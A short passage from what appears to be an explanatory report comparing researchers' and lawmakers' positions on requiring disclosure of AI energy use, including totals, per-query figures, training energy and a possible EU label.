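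Some researchers want more disclosure, but they differ on what it should include. Joshi argues that any statistical summary is misleading without the system's total energy use. Garland and Heneghan ask for detailed conditions alongside each per-query figure but don't ask for a total. Bauckloh and colleagues conclude that mandatory reporting encourages efficiency but cannot meet climate goals by itself. Aswani and colleagues take no position on whether companies should have to disclose.

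Lawmakers have concentrated on totals and on training. California's legislature chose to require companies to report totals. Senator Markey's bill proposed voluntary reporting for AI, and Sergey Lagodinsky wants the EU to enforce its existing rule on training energy. The European Commission is studying how to measure the energy used to answer queries. That study could lead to a label, but not necessarily to published totals.
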